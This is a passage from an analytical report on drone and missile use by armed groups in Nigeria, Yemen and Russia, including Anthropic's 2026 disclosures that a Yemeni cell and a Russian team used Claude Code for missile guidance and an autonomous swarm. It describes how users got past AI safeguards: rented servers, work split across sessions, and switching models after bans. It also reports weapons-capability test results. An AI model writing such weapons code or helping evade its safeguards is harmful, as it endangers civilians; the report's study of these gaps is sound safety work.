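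Two accounts use the word "lock", which leaves slightly more doubt about whether software helps guide the drones. Corey-Boulet and colleagues describe a quadcopter that locks on to a Russian vehicle before it dives, and Lyammouri and Milnes write of operators who adjust the lock between strikes. This could mean that tracking software follows a target the pilot has picked, which would be terminal guidance, or that the pilot keeps the vehicle in the middle of the screen. Lyammouri and Milnes credit the pilots' skill, describe no such software, and state that every system on record in the region is guided by camera. No published evidence shows any of these groups using a weapon that selects its own targets.

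### Bans, import rules and air defence

Nigeria's response to the attacks of December 2024 first affected civilians. On 15 January 2025 the air force command for the north-east announced an immediate ban on drone flights across the region, according to PRNigeria's *Military bans unauthorized drone operations in northeast, gives reasons* (2025). The ban covers Borno, Yobe and Adamawa states, where the insurgency has been worst. The command said it had to keep the airspace safe for all operators, and cited a passenger on an aid flight from Maiduguri to Monguno. 21st Century Chronicle reported that a search at the helipad on 7 January had found the passenger with a drone.

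The ban gives soldiers a simple rule, because any drone that the military has not approved is suspect. It stops people who submit to searches and apply for permits, but it has not kept ISWAP from flying drones. The group's four simultaneous attacks came nine months after the ban, and ACLED's count of its drone attacks rose from ten to 15 during 2026.

Aid agencies use drones to map camps and flood damage, and farmers use them to survey and spray crops, so a ban removes a useful tool in an area that is short of food and hard to reach by road. No one has published an estimate of this loss. The ban probably has a modest effect on most farmers in the north-east, because few could afford a drone. It probably affects aid agencies more, because they have to send staff along dangerous roads to inspect places they could have surveyed by drone.

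National rules on drone ownership existed before the ban. Nigeria's civil aviation regulations require commercial operators to hold a certificate, and importers need security clearance. The Institute for Security Studies' *Drones in the hands of insurgents* proposes also registering shop-bought drones, as many African countries do with mobile phones. A register might help investigators trace a recovered drone to its first buyer, but it would do little about drones smuggled across desert borders. ADF Magazine blames porous borders and weak import controls for making the technology easy to get.

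Lyammouri and Milnes found that defenders used jammers, interceptors or missiles against the drones in only ten of the 245 incidents. Soldiers fired rifles or other conventional weapons at them in 18 more, with five drones confirmed shot down. Nigeria has since bought handheld jammers and begun training staff on a radar that detects drones.

In *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars*, a study for the Pentagon's Africa Center for Strategic Studies, Nate Allen (2026) concludes that cheap drones have given armed groups an advantage and that governments need layered defences, in which radar, jammers, guns and interceptors compensate for one another's weaknesses. Few successful defences are on record. The clearest are six cases, most of them in Nigeria, in which fighter planes responded to a combined drone and ground assault and either drove the attackers off or held them at the perimeter.

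The remaining evidence comes from simulation. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that layered defences would cut expected losses by 48 to 89 percent, depending on the site, at about $2 million per site. They also estimate that smoke grenades, which block the pilot's view, would reduce casualties by roughly a fifth even at a base with no other protection, but they found no case of soldiers in the region using smoke against a drone. No one has tested the equipment in Sahelian heat and dust, and the researchers call their results illustrative. In their model the layered system stops only about half of fibre-optic drones, so a government that relied mainly on jammers could find them out of date soon after delivery.

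Governments have also responded with armed drones. *A Recurring Pattern* (Vandermeersch, 2026), a joint investigation by Bellingcat and Jeune Afrique, found evidence that Mali's strikes often hit vehicles and places of trade in civilian areas in the north, although Mali presents them as precise attacks on terrorists. An analyst Dass interviewed thinks such campaigns may have pushed the armed groups to start using drones.

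## Yemen: Houthi weapons from imported parts, and an attempt to write guidance software with AI

Lyammouri and Milnes concluded that armed groups in the Sahel could mount frequent advanced drone attacks only if they gained an industrial base or a state sponsor. The Houthis, a movement from Yemen's mountainous north, have both. They took the capital, Sana'a, in 2014 and have ruled the north-west since, despite a long war against the recognised government and its Saudi and Emirati allies. Iran gives them designs, advisers and the parts that are hardest to make, and Yemeni workshops do a growing share of the remaining work.

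When the Houthis entered Sana'a, their most advanced weapons were rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles, according to *From Smugglers to Supply Chains*, a February 2026 study by the American think tank The Century Foundation. They have since attacked targets 2,000 kilometres away with missiles and 2,600 kilometres away with drones. The study conservatively counts more than 1,800 missile and drone strikes, and the Houthis carried out over 115 complex attacks on ships between October 2023 and October 2025. American forces bombed them for about two months in 2025, until the two sides agreed a truce. By September 2026 the Houthis were on the offensive again and claimed to have captured an island in the Bab al-Mandab strait, the southern entrance to the Red Sea, according to *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons* (2026), an AFP report published by Naharnet.

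### An embargo with no end date

The UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo on the Houthis in April 2015. It requires every state to keep weapons, and technical help with weapons, from reaching them. Unlike the embargo on Libya, which covered all sides, it applies only to the Houthis and their allies, so states that arm the Yemeni government do not break it.

The embargo is open-ended, according to What's In Blue's *Yemen* (2025), so lifting it would require a Security Council vote, which any permanent member could veto. The asset freezes and travel bans on named people, however, lapse unless the Council renews them each November. United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of 2140 Yemen Sanctions Regime for One Year* (2025) records that the 2025 renewal passed with 13 votes, with China and Russia abstaining. The 2026 vote was unanimous. Xinhua's *UN Security Council reauthorizes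 Yemen sanctions* (2026) reports that the new resolution condemns Houthi attacks on Saudi Arabia and threats to shipping, and that the panel of experts on Yemen will grow from four members to six.

The Council has been slower to deal with dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, although they make up most of what investigators now find on its way to the Houthis. According to Libnanews' *Yémen : sanctions reconduites, embargo à renforcer* (2026), it still has to specify controls on such components before January 2027, when the embargo will be more than eleven years old.

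### Iranian missiles with foreign parts

In June 2025 the National Resistance Forces, a pro-government armed faction, stopped a dhow, a traditional trading vessel, sailing from Djibouti to a Houthi port with about 750 tons of cargo. CENTCOM's *Yemeni Partners Successfully Interdict Massive Iranian Weapons Shipment Bound for the Houthis* (2025), an American military press release, lists hundreds of missiles, warheads, seekers (which help a missile find its target) and components. The Century Foundation's more specific inventory includes at least six anti-ship cruise missiles, more than 50 seeker heads, over a hundred drone engines, and dozens of parts for an anti-aircraft missile.

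Conflict Armament Research traces weapons from war zones back to their sources. Its report *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* covers more than 800 missile and drone components from seizures in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025, though passages that The Jerusalem Post quotes tie all 800 to the June 2025 ship. The investigators could link only 5 percent of the components, roughly 40, to Iranian production.

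The study's list of 16 countries and territories includes Iran, and it records where the companies whose brands appear on the parts have their headquarters. These places range from China and Russia to Germany, Japan, Ukraine and the United States. Press accounts have misreported this finding. AlTaher writes in *Houthis expand arsenal with drones and missiles from Iran* that the other 95 percent came from 16 other countries and territories. A brand does not show which factory made a part or who sold it, and some of the components that Conflict Armament Research has traced in weapons were counterfeit. A company on the list may therefore have had nothing to do with the part that carries its name.

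The labels on the parts are better evidence of who organised the shipment. They carried codes that matched each component to one of at least ten missile types, and they used the missiles' Iranian names. One anti-aircraft missile, for example, was labelled the 358 rather than the Saqr, its Houthi name. Conflict Armament Research thinks the labels were probably assembly instructions. Rob Hunter-Perkins, its head of research, called the shipments "DIY kits". Some of the electronics were less than two years old, so the Houthis were not just receiving leftovers from an old stockpile.

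The low Iranian share is therefore a poor measure of Iran's role. Iran depends heavily on foreign electronics for its own missiles, and it can design and integrate a weapon whose chips nearly all carry foreign brands.

### How much the Houthis make themselves

Researchers at the Century Foundation built a database of more than 370 items from almost 140 seizures on land and at sea, and interviewed about 150 experts, officials and confidential sources. Between 2015 and 2018, 37.5 percent of the seized items came from Iran and 5 percent from China. Between 2021 and 2025, Iran's share was 21 percent and China's was 35 percent. In 2024 and 2025, more than 80 percent of the items were materials for making weapons, and the rest were complete weapons.

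Iran's share here is about four times its share in the other study, but the two figures measure different things. The Century Foundation counted seized items by origin, so a crate of missile parts from Iran may count as one Iranian item. Conflict Armament Research looked at the individual components inside.

Other evidence also points to local production. From about 2018, Houthi media showed workers moulding drone bodies and assembling mines. Around 2020, UN investigators and other specialists noticed missiles and drones that were more poorly made than the earlier Iranian-made ones, and concluded that they were being assembled in Yemen. Satellite images show more light at night around six sites that probably make or store weapons, with the sharpest rise between 2023 and 2025. The lights are the weakest evidence, because a busy warehouse and a factory look much the same from space.

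Seizure records are also biased, because they show only what the authorities caught, which depends on where they looked. Only five ballistic missile motors bound for the Houthis have been captured in the whole war, all in one shipment in January 2024, although the Houthis have fired hundreds of ballistic missiles. Seizures of commercial goods surged partly because shipping companies diverted containers to Aden, which the government controls, after the United States designated the Houthis a terrorist organisation and American and Israeli strikes damaged their ports. Between July and October 2025, officials in Aden found dozens of prohibited shipments, one of them filling 44 containers, that included drones, drone parts and precision machine tools. Similar cargo may have been reaching Houthi ports uninspected for some time before the diversion.

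Conflict Armament Research takes the labelled kits as a sign that the Houthis still depend on outside suppliers and that their industry has limits, while the Century Foundation stresses how far that industry has come. The two studies mostly describe different weapons. The Houthis can build a large part of their mines and drones from imported materials. For missiles, they make the bodies, fuel and explosives but still need Iran for designs, motors, fins and guidance systems. The Houthi leader, Abdul-Malik al-Houthi, claimed in October 2025 that Yemen led the Arab world in military industry. The Century Foundation found this claim exaggerated, but less far-fetched than it sounds.

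### What interdiction can still catch

An embargo can disrupt the supply of missiles that arrive as kits, because a missile is useless without its motor or seeker. Patrols that catch a few critical parts can delay a weapon even if the rest gets through. Those parts also come from one country. But they travel in small boats among many others, and Hunter-Perkins pointed out that disassembled weapons are harder to detect than whole ones. According to the officials who seized the June 2025 ship, its crew said they had made the same trip twelve times in the previous eighteen months. The officials have an interest in making the trade look large, but even half that number would mean that several cargoes arrived for the one that was seized.

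Drones and mines are harder to stop because they are made from ordinary goods. These goods arrive by boat from Iran, through ports in the Horn of Africa, on commercial container ships and by lorry from the Gulf. International naval patrols concentrate on the boats from Iran. When the authorities close one route, Houthi and Iranian managers send more through the others. China raised the price of rebel drones in Myanmar largely by policing one border, but a similar effort against the Houthis would have to cover every port from which a small boat can reach the Yemeni coast.

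Stricter controls would also hurt civilians. Between 2023 and 2025, two alleged front companies in Djibouti imported an estimated 7,500 to 8,500 tons of ammonium nitrate and other chemicals that later went to Houthi areas. Ammonium nitrate is used in explosives and as a common fertiliser. Banning such imports outright would make food more expensive in one of the world's poorest countries, so inspectors have to decide which buyers to trust.

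The Yemeni security services who would do much of this work often go unpaid. Their Saudi and Emirati backers fell out so badly that Saudi Arabia bombed forces aligned with the Emirates around the turn of 2026. Yemeni officials say the Emirates and Oman do not answer their requests for help with investigations. The Century Foundation wants outside governments to concentrate on a few critical points in the supply chain and to fund the local services steadily. XCEPT, a research programme on cross-border conflict, summarises the study's conclusion more bleakly. It says that only coordinated action by several states could constrain the Houthi programme, and that such action is becoming less likely.

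The embargo has nonetheless changed what the Houthis can get. Before 2015, Iranian cargo planes allegedly flew weapons straight into Sana'a. The blockade and patrols made such flights impossible and probably encouraged the move to kits and local workshops. But supply from the workshops is now harder to interrupt than the flights were.

### A coding agent in northern Yemen

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published by the American AI company Anthropic in September 2026, describes a cell in northern Yemen that used the company's model Claude on three weapons programmes. Customs officers can open a container of imported parts, but they could not inspect this help because it never crossed a border in physical form. One programme was a guided rocket that would home on its target in the last phase of flight. Another was a multi-stage ballistic missile with an intended range of more than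 2,000 kilometres. The third was a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, a warhead that separates from its booster and manoeuvres towards the target at more than five times the speed of sound.

The cell used Claude Code, a coding agent that writes, runs and corrects software with little human help. Anthropic found that it replaced human software engineers in work on guidance, navigation and control. Navigation software estimates where a vehicle is and how fast it is moving, guidance software works out the path to the target, and control software moves the fins or other steering surfaces to keep the vehicle on that path. The users ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and another reviewing the code. Claude also helped run flight simulations.

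Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the cell's requests. At some point the cell fired a guided rocket, and within hours the users returned to Claude to work out why it had failed. That is how the company learned of the test. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon.

Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the cell and passed information to governments and other companies. It also found that the cell had already built a set of simulation tools that run offline, without Claude or commercial engineering software. Banning accounts cannot take back code that a model has already written, so Anthropic's general statement about its weapons cases, that such bans "shut down the whole operation", is too strong for Yemen. The cell may also be able to continue with an open-weight model, which no company can withdraw.

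### Who the cell worked for

Everything known about the cell comes from Anthropic. The company has not published the conversations, the code or its reasons for concluding that the users were in northern Yemen, and it concedes that it could see only part of the programme. The rocket's failure is inferred from what the users asked afterwards. Anthropic also has a reputation to protect, and the report makes its monitoring look effective. But the report also admits that Claude helped people who were building missiles, which a company seeking only good publicity would be unlikely to disclose, and the account is specific enough to be credible in outline.

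Anthropic does not name the Houthis, but AFP's judgment that the case probably involves them is reasonable, because they control most of northern Yemen and it is difficult to imagine anyone test-firing a guided rocket there without their knowledge. The cell could still have been a university group, a contractor or a small unit far from the main missile programme. Its reliance on a commercial chatbot for guidance software would indicate a serious shortage of Houthi engineers only if it was part of the main programme.

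Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthi political bureau, called it "unreasonable and illogical" that the group would rely on open sources to develop weapons, and said its forces had modern production technology of their own (El Deeb, 2026, *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI*, Associated Press). His argument that the Houthis wouldn't need such help doesn't explain who fired the rocket. It also exaggerates their independence, since the June 2025 shipment contained the seekers and missile parts that he implied they could make. But he has a point about motive, because Houthi missiles with Iranian guidance already fly 2,000 kilometres, the range the cell was trying to reach. The aim may have been to depend less on Iran, whose war with the United States and Israel in 2026 made it a less certain supplier, but nobody has produced evidence of this.

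### How much the software mattered

In *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026), published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, Akash Shah sees the case as a turning point. He argues that armed groups have usually lacked trained engineers, and that the cell used AI to get round the shortage. According to Shah, this is the first publicly documented case of an armed group using a commercial coding agent on this scale to do engineers' work on ballistic missile range and accuracy. He finds a similar pattern in a freelance Russian team that used Claude to design a drone swarm, and expects other groups to follow.

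Shah is right that the shortage matters. Specialists need years to learn to write guidance software for a fast rocket, and the Houthis' record suggests that they have found it harder to build up that knowledge than stocks of parts. But his description goes further than Anthropic's evidence. The only weapon the cell is known to have fired was a rocket, which failed, and there is no sign that any ballistic missile became more accurate. Software would do little for range anyway, which depends mainly on the missile's motor, fuel and weight.

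Anthropic also writes that in all its cases of weapons development, the people involved used Claude on hardware they could already get and already understood. On this account, Claude supplied the programming skills missing from a cell that already knew rockets, rather than turning novices into missile engineers.

The seizures help to show that the Houthis still import parts a programmer cannot supply, including missile motors, fins and the sensors that guidance software needs to work. A simulation also needs accurate figures for how a particular rocket behaves, and some of those come only from firing it. Each test uses up a rocket and risks attracting an air strike. AI can shorten the time between tests by helping to find out what went wrong, which is apparently what the cell wanted when it came back within hours. This could be a large advantage over many firings, but one failed firing is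 not enough to judge how large, and nobody has compared the cell's progress with what it would have managed without Claude.

The balance could shift fairly soon, because coding agents have improved quickly and none of the weapons cases in Anthropic's report involved its strongest models. If writing the software becomes easy for everyone, motors, sensors and test ranges will matter more to a weapons programme, and so will the patrols that look for them.

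The rule that applied directly to the cell was a company's usage policy. The embargo forbids technical help to the Houthis as well as weapons, and its wording is probably broad enough to cover an AI model that writes missile code for them, but it binds states. The United States could meet its duty under the embargo only by requiring AI companies to look for such users, and in this case the company looked voluntarily.

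### Guidance is not autonomy

As Anthropic describes them, none of the three programmes was an attempt to build an autonomous weapon. A person enters a ballistic missile's target coordinates before launch, and better guidance only makes the missile land closer to them. On the scale from piloted flight to swarm, such a missile belongs with weapons that fly a pre-set route, whatever its speed or range.

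The guided rocket is a slightly less clear case. It was meant to home in on a target at the end of its flight, and Anthropic does not say whether a person would have picked that target or the rocket would have found its own. The Russian swarm is very different, because its designers wanted the software to choose among targets, including people.

A more accurate missile can spare the houses around a military base, or it can hit a hospital that somebody chose to attack. In both cases, a court could examine a person's decision. For an armed group with a long record of firing at cities and merchant ships, better guidance may be a more dangerous improvement than autonomy. But it raises the old questions about who ordered an attack, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover it.

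### Whether Houthi drones recognise ships

Claims that the Houthis already use autonomous weapons mostly concern ships. The reasoning is that a drone on a pre-set route would miss a moving ship, so Houthi drones must recognise ships by machine vision, software that interprets camera images.

There are simpler explanations. Merchant ships broadcast their positions, and observers on other vessels or on shore can report them. An operator can steer a drone or an explosive boat by its camera, as long as the link holds. Anti-ship missiles have carried seekers for decades, many of which use radar to find large metal objects at sea. The seized cargo contained more than 50 seeker heads, and Yemeni sources told The Century Foundation that commercial containers also brought in cameras and guidance systems. Such parts are consistent with machine vision, but a human pilot could also use the cameras. No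 published examination of a recovered Houthi drone appears to have found software that can distinguish a ship from waves.

The pattern of the attacks also counts against the claim that software chose the ships. From late 2023 the Houthis said they were attacking vessels linked to Israel, and later to the United States and Britain. A camera cannot detect such links, which come from ownership records and port calls. The Houthis also hit ships that no longer had these links, a mistake typical of people working from old registers. It is much more likely that a person chose each ship and the weapon only had to find it.

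Machine vision could still help with that last step, and the Houthis could obtain the technology. Ukrainian officers said in 2025 that they had found an object-recognition processor in a Russian version of the Shahed drone. If Russia shares the improvement with Iran, it could reach the Houthis as other Iranian designs have. A drone that used it to follow a ship its operator had chosen would have terminal guidance, while one that patrolled a shipping lane and attacked the first ship it recognised would be an autonomous weapon. Such a weapon could not distinguish a warship's supply vessel from a grain carrier unless its developers had trained the software to do so.

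The Houthis' 358 missile comes closer to autonomy than any drone they are known to have. American officials who described captured examples in 2020 said it flies to an area and circles in a figure of eight while its sensors look for an aircraft to attack. If that is accurate, the missile selects its own target within an area chosen by a person. The Houthis have used it to shoot down as many as 25 American Reaper drones, according to The Century Foundation, at a cost to the United States of more than $750 million. Reapers carry no crew, and the missile is less likely to hit the wrong aircraft over the Houthi front lines, where few others fly, than over a busy airport. It is not publicly known whether the operator can call the missile off once it starts circling.

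## Russia, 2026: a freelance team's autonomous drone swarm, and what public AI models can do

A small team in Russia used Claude to work on drones that would pick their own targets. Anthropic disclosed the case in September 2026, along with that of the cell in northern Yemen, which used the same coding agent to make missiles and rockets fly better. The Russian project is the clearest documented attempt by people outside a state programme to build a fully autonomous weapon, though there is no sign that it reached a test flight.

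### The design of the swarm

The team called its project DronDoc or Serafim. It planned a swarm of FPV drones, flown by software instead of pilots, that would dive into their targets and explode. The drones would share information and keep working together if some failed. A small language model on board would choose between attacking, observing and returning to base, and other software would steer the drone on its final approach and trigger the detonation. "Person" was one of the target categories, and no human had to approve a strike. The British swarm tested in Wales, by contrast, waited for a human order.

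To teach the software whom to attack, the team trained an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, on combat footage from Ukraine. The categories were "enemy" and "friendly", and the team listed Russian systems as friendly. Anthropic mentions no category for civilians, although the planned area of operations included front-line cities in Ukraine, where many civilians still live. If the classifier had only these two categories, it would have had to label a farmer on a tractor as either enemy or friendly.

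The team began work in mid-May 2026. Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted up to August, so the team had at most three and a half months before it lost its accounts. By then it had run the software in simulation and loaded some of its code onto real circuit boards connected to the simulation, a normal step between writing software and flying it. Anthropic reports no flight, no explosives and no use against anyone, whereas the Yemeni cell fired a rocket.

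The team therefore had a design for an autonomous weapon but could not field one. The hardest problem, telling Ukrainian soldiers from Russian ones, was probably still ahead. A simulation can show whether drones divide up their tasks properly, but it is a poor test of whether a classifier trained on combat videos could make that distinction through smoke, with a small camera, at high speed.

As with Yemen, all the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has not published the code or the conversations. *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026), an article in the independent Russian outlet The Insider, relies on the company's account and adds no other evidence.

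### Between a private team and the Russian state

Anthropic believes the people behind Serafim were a small, specialised freelance team with civilian and military clients, not a Russian state body. It linked nine accounts to the team, which used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. It also found that the team had ties to a regional university and a federal research centre associated with the Russian Academy of Sciences.

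The team said it had money from three state sources. One was the Advanced Research Foundation, which according to The Insider is sometimes compared to DARPA, the American military's research agency. The others were the National Technology Initiative, a government programme for new industries, and the Ministry of Defence. Anthropic could not verify any of this funding, and freelancers have reason to exaggerate official backing to impress clients and other funders. But the claim is plausible. T-invariant's *“Aerokitties” Fly in Swarms* reports that leading Russian universities host the research groups behind drone swarms, and that the state recruits students and even schoolchildren into drone development. In that system the same engineers could easily have a university post, a state grant and private clients.

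The source of the money affects who is legally responsible. If the team worked on its own initiative and hoped to sell the swarm, its work does not legally count as Russia's. Under the contra judgment, a grant alone would probably not change that. If the defence ministry had ordered the swarm and directed the work, the team would be much closer to an arms contractor. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol, to which Russia is a party, requires a state, but not a freelance programmer, to check whether a new weapon it studies, develops or acquires would be unlawful.

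Russia may not have needed the team's help. In a study for the think tank CSIS, Bondar (2026) concludes that Russia has probably already used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found no equipment for an operator to control them, but enough computing power to run AI software on board. The drones also appeared to use visual markings to fly as a group. This evidence comes from one side in the war, but it is stronger than most claims about autonomous strikes because it rests partly on captured hardware.

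Akash Shah argues in the GNET article that such groups use AI to make up for a shortage of engineers. This fits the Yemeni cell better than the Russian team, which seems to have been a group of specialists already. Claude probably helped the Russian team work faster. The team classed Russian systems as friendly, so its most likely customer was the Russian army.

### How well AI models write drone software

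On the day it disclosed these cases, Anthropic published the results of its own weapons tests in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). The drone tests used four Anthropic models (Opus 5, Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5) and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

In the main test, each model wrote a program to fly a simulated quadcopter into a vehicle, rather than flying it directly. After each launch, the model received the kind of record an engineer would collect from a test flight, and it could change the program before the next launch. Each model had 12 launches per attempt and five attempts at each of nine settings, or 540 launches in total. The easiest setting was a brightly coloured car parked in an empty field. In the hardest settings, the vehicle was camouflaged, dodged the drone or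 stood among decoys. Early failures counted towards the score, so the results reflect both how quickly a model found a working solution and how good that solution was.

| Share of launches that hit the vehicle | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, clearly visible car | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Visible car at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
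| All nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

When the vehicle's colour blended into the background, only Opus 5 hit it, on 8 percent of launches. No model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evasive or surrounded by decoys. Each setting had 60 launches, so the difference between 20 and 17 percent is two hits and means little, but the difference between 80 and 5 percent is far too large to be chance. Nearly all of Kimi K3's hits were on the parked car.

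Mythos is generally the more capable class of model, but Opus 5 did better in this test. A company that put safeguards only on its most powerful models would have left them off the model that did best of the five at writing this software.

A second test covered dropping a small bomb from a quadcopter, which armed groups already do by hand. The models did much better at this. A flight counted as a success if its typical miss was under five metres, roughly the distance within which a grenade kills. Against a still, marked target, Kimi K3 succeeded on 83 percent of flights and the other models on 92 percent or more. Against a target moving at about three metres per second, Kimi K3 succeeded on 53 percent and the best model on 77 percent. In gusting wind, only Opus 5 succeeded with any regularity, on 28 percent of flights. So Kimi K3, the open-weight model, came closest to the others on the task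 most like what insurgents do now.

In the third test, satellite navigation failed or gave false positions. Opus 5 came within five metres of its destination on about a third of flights when the signal dropped out. Kimi K3 ended up more than 100 metres away under every kind of interference, and no model succeeded in the hardest setting.

### What the simulations leave out

The simulated world was much simpler than the real one, so a program that could recognise a car there might fail on a road with shadows, dust and other traffic. In other ways the tests were harder than real life. Some drones in service have better cameras than the simulated one, or a separate module that keeps track of the target, which would have removed the main cause of failure in the harder settings. The models also had no internet access, no complete solutions to copy and little human help. For these reasons Anthropic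 regards the results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

That is reasonable for the software, but a program that works in simulation is not yet a weapon. Somebody still has to obtain aircraft and explosives and fix problems that arise in flight, and Anthropic accepts that nothing replaces tests on real hardware. The researchers also did not compare people with and without a model's help, so the tests do not show how much a model would help a particular group.

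Anthropic competes with Moonshot and sells closed models, which customers can use only through services it controls, so it has a commercial interest in warning about open-weight models. But its results also reflect poorly on its own products, since Opus 5 was by far the best at hitting a car.

The main test also covered only terminal guidance. The researchers marked the vehicle in the first camera frame, and the program had to follow it. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes a test that comes closer to finding a target. Andon Labs, an AI testing company, ran 15 public models from three developers on five tasks that a drone needs to find and follow a particular person in an office. Its staff had solved the same tasks with help from coding agents. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched or beat the staff's results on four of the five tasks in at least one run, but its average matched or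 beat them on only three. It was poor at building a map of the office from video. On a real drone it followed the person more closely than the staff's software did, but it could not find its way between rooms and flew at a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

The drone flew slowly in a single office with few people, and AI companies have released stronger models since. The test also did not cover the task that matters most for Serafim. Fable 5 had a photograph of the person it was looking for, whereas the Russian team's software was meant to decide which strangers were enemies. No public test has measured how often a model would get that wrong.

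### Autopilots, tracking modules and online marketplaces

A team like the Russian one can start with a free autopilot, the software that keeps a drone steady and flies it along a route. One of the best known, PX4, runs commercial aircraft across the drone industry, according to Dronecode, the Linux Foundation project behind it. Another, ArduPilot, began as a hobbyists' project nearly 20 years ago. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reports that Ukraine's security service used it to attack Russian bomber bases in June 2025, and that ArduPilot's original creators were in awe. The attack also raised the question of whether volunteer programmers might become military targets, which OpenUK's *Open source drone warfare and vibe coding on the battlefield* (2025) put to Amanda Brock, who heads the British open-source organisation.

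Restricting autopilots makes little sense because they have been public for years, farmers and rescue teams depend on them, and they do not select targets. The standard definition of open-source software also rules out licences that exclude a field of use, so a project that banned military use would no longer be open source.

Tracking modules, the add-ons that provide terminal guidance, are easier to control. Russia and Ukraine have both been working on drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), and Anthropic says current Ukrainian FPV drones have the function. Companies make these modules for armies, so governments know who the makers are and can require a licence for each export, though licensing does not cover modules that soldiers lose or sell. For now, an armed group that wanted terminal guidance would probably gain more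 from a module that already works than from months with a coding agent. If so, controls on the module makers matter more than controls on AI companies.

Online marketplaces are a weaker point of control. China bans exports of civilian drones for military use, but a Chinese seller confirmed to The Jerusalem Post that a "model plane" listed on Alibaba was a working copy of the Shahed attack drone, according to Small Wars Journal's *Alibaba Sellers Offer Shahed Drone Copies for Russia Delivery* (2026). A marketplace can see the seller, the listing and often the buyer's messages, which is more than a customs officer can learn from a parcel. It could use this information to remove such listings and report the sellers. But it earns money from sales, and a seller it removes can return under a new name. The journalists identified this drone by asking the seller, which the marketplace could also have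 done.

### A voice-controlled gun

OpenAI had already faced a simpler case in January 2025, when a video spread of an engineer, known online as STS 3D, giving spoken orders to a motorised rifle. He told ChatGPT that he was under attack from the front left and front right, and the rifle turned and fired what seemed to be blanks at the nearby walls. OpenAI cut him off for breaking its rules, which forbid customers to use its services to develop or use weapons. The company told Tangermann, who reported the case in *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*, that it had found the breach before Tangermann asked about it.

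The gun was not an autonomous weapon, because the engineer decided when to fire and roughly where, and ChatGPT turned his words into instructions for the motors. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* pointed out that many open-source models could do the same. The ban therefore took away a convenient voice interface, but he still had the rifle and the motors. His use of ChatGPT also can't have been hard to detect, because he had published the evidence himself.

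OpenAI had announced a partnership the previous month with Anduril, an American maker of armed drones and missiles, to build defences against drones. A defence contractor arguably warrants different treatment from a man with a rifle in a workshop, because a contractor answers to a government and to procurement law. But making that distinction leaves a private company to decide which weapons its models may help with, and the company can change its decision when its business changes.

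### Whether AI companies can act as gatekeepers

The best argument that AI companies can help control these weapons is that they see evidence nobody else sees. UN investigators could not establish whether a Kargu-2 in Libya had chosen its own target. In the Russian case, Anthropic could read what the team wanted its software to do, including the category for people and the order to detonate, before any drone was known to have flown. Inspectors normally work from wreckage, so they hardly ever get this kind of evidence, and never so early.

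Companies can also act on what they see without waiting for a court or a Security Council vote. Anthropic banned the accounts and added new classifiers, which are filters that detect and block requests about weapons. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, writes that security experts mostly welcomed the company's report, but notes that it gives no figures for the overall scale of misuse. Without those figures, readers cannot tell whether the six weapons cases it describes are most of what happened or a small fraction.

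The Russian case also shows how much a determined user can do before a company notices. Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia, but the team bypassed the restriction by sending its traffic through rented servers. In all the weapons-building cases, users spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. A procurement manager in Moscow, whom Anthropic also caught, was even harder to detect because requests for price quotes and supplier lists look like ordinary office work.

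A ban does not always last. In one of Anthropic's biological cases, the operator of a platform for virologists was back within days of losing its accounts, and later began sending another company's model the requests that Claude would refuse. A ban also does not remove what users have saved in their own files, which included the Russian team's code and the Yemeni cell's simulation tools. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that banning a consultant's account had no effect on a mass surveillance system in Mali that he had built with Claude, because it ran on locally installed models.

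Open-weight models are the biggest gap, because their developers cannot see who uses them or take them back. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026. Developers of such models share no standard for when a release is safe, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes tying the degree of openness to tests of risk. Safety training doesn't solve the problem, because users can remove it. In a pilot study, Hadley's organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism (Hadley, *Guardrails Under Test*, 2026). About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what a web search would find. Two models whose safety training had been removed by outsiders complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests.

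Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked among the safest in the study along with Claude, so the safest models were not all closed. That ranking holds only while the safety training is in place. The study used single text questions with no follow-up and did not test whether a model could write working drone software.

The simulated tests are the better guide to that, and they suggest that AI companies still control access to something valuable. Opus 5 hit the vehicle about twelve times as often as Kimi K3 across the nine settings, so a group that lost access to the best closed models would fall back on tools that were much worse at hitting moving targets. But Kimi K3 was close behind on dropping a payload on a still target, and Anthropic expects the rest of the gap to close in time. A Lawfare article that makes a similar argument about hacking notes that an earlier Kimi model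 could compete on structured cybersecurity tasks with American models released a month or two before it. By restricting access, AI companies can therefore delay such groups, but probably not for long.

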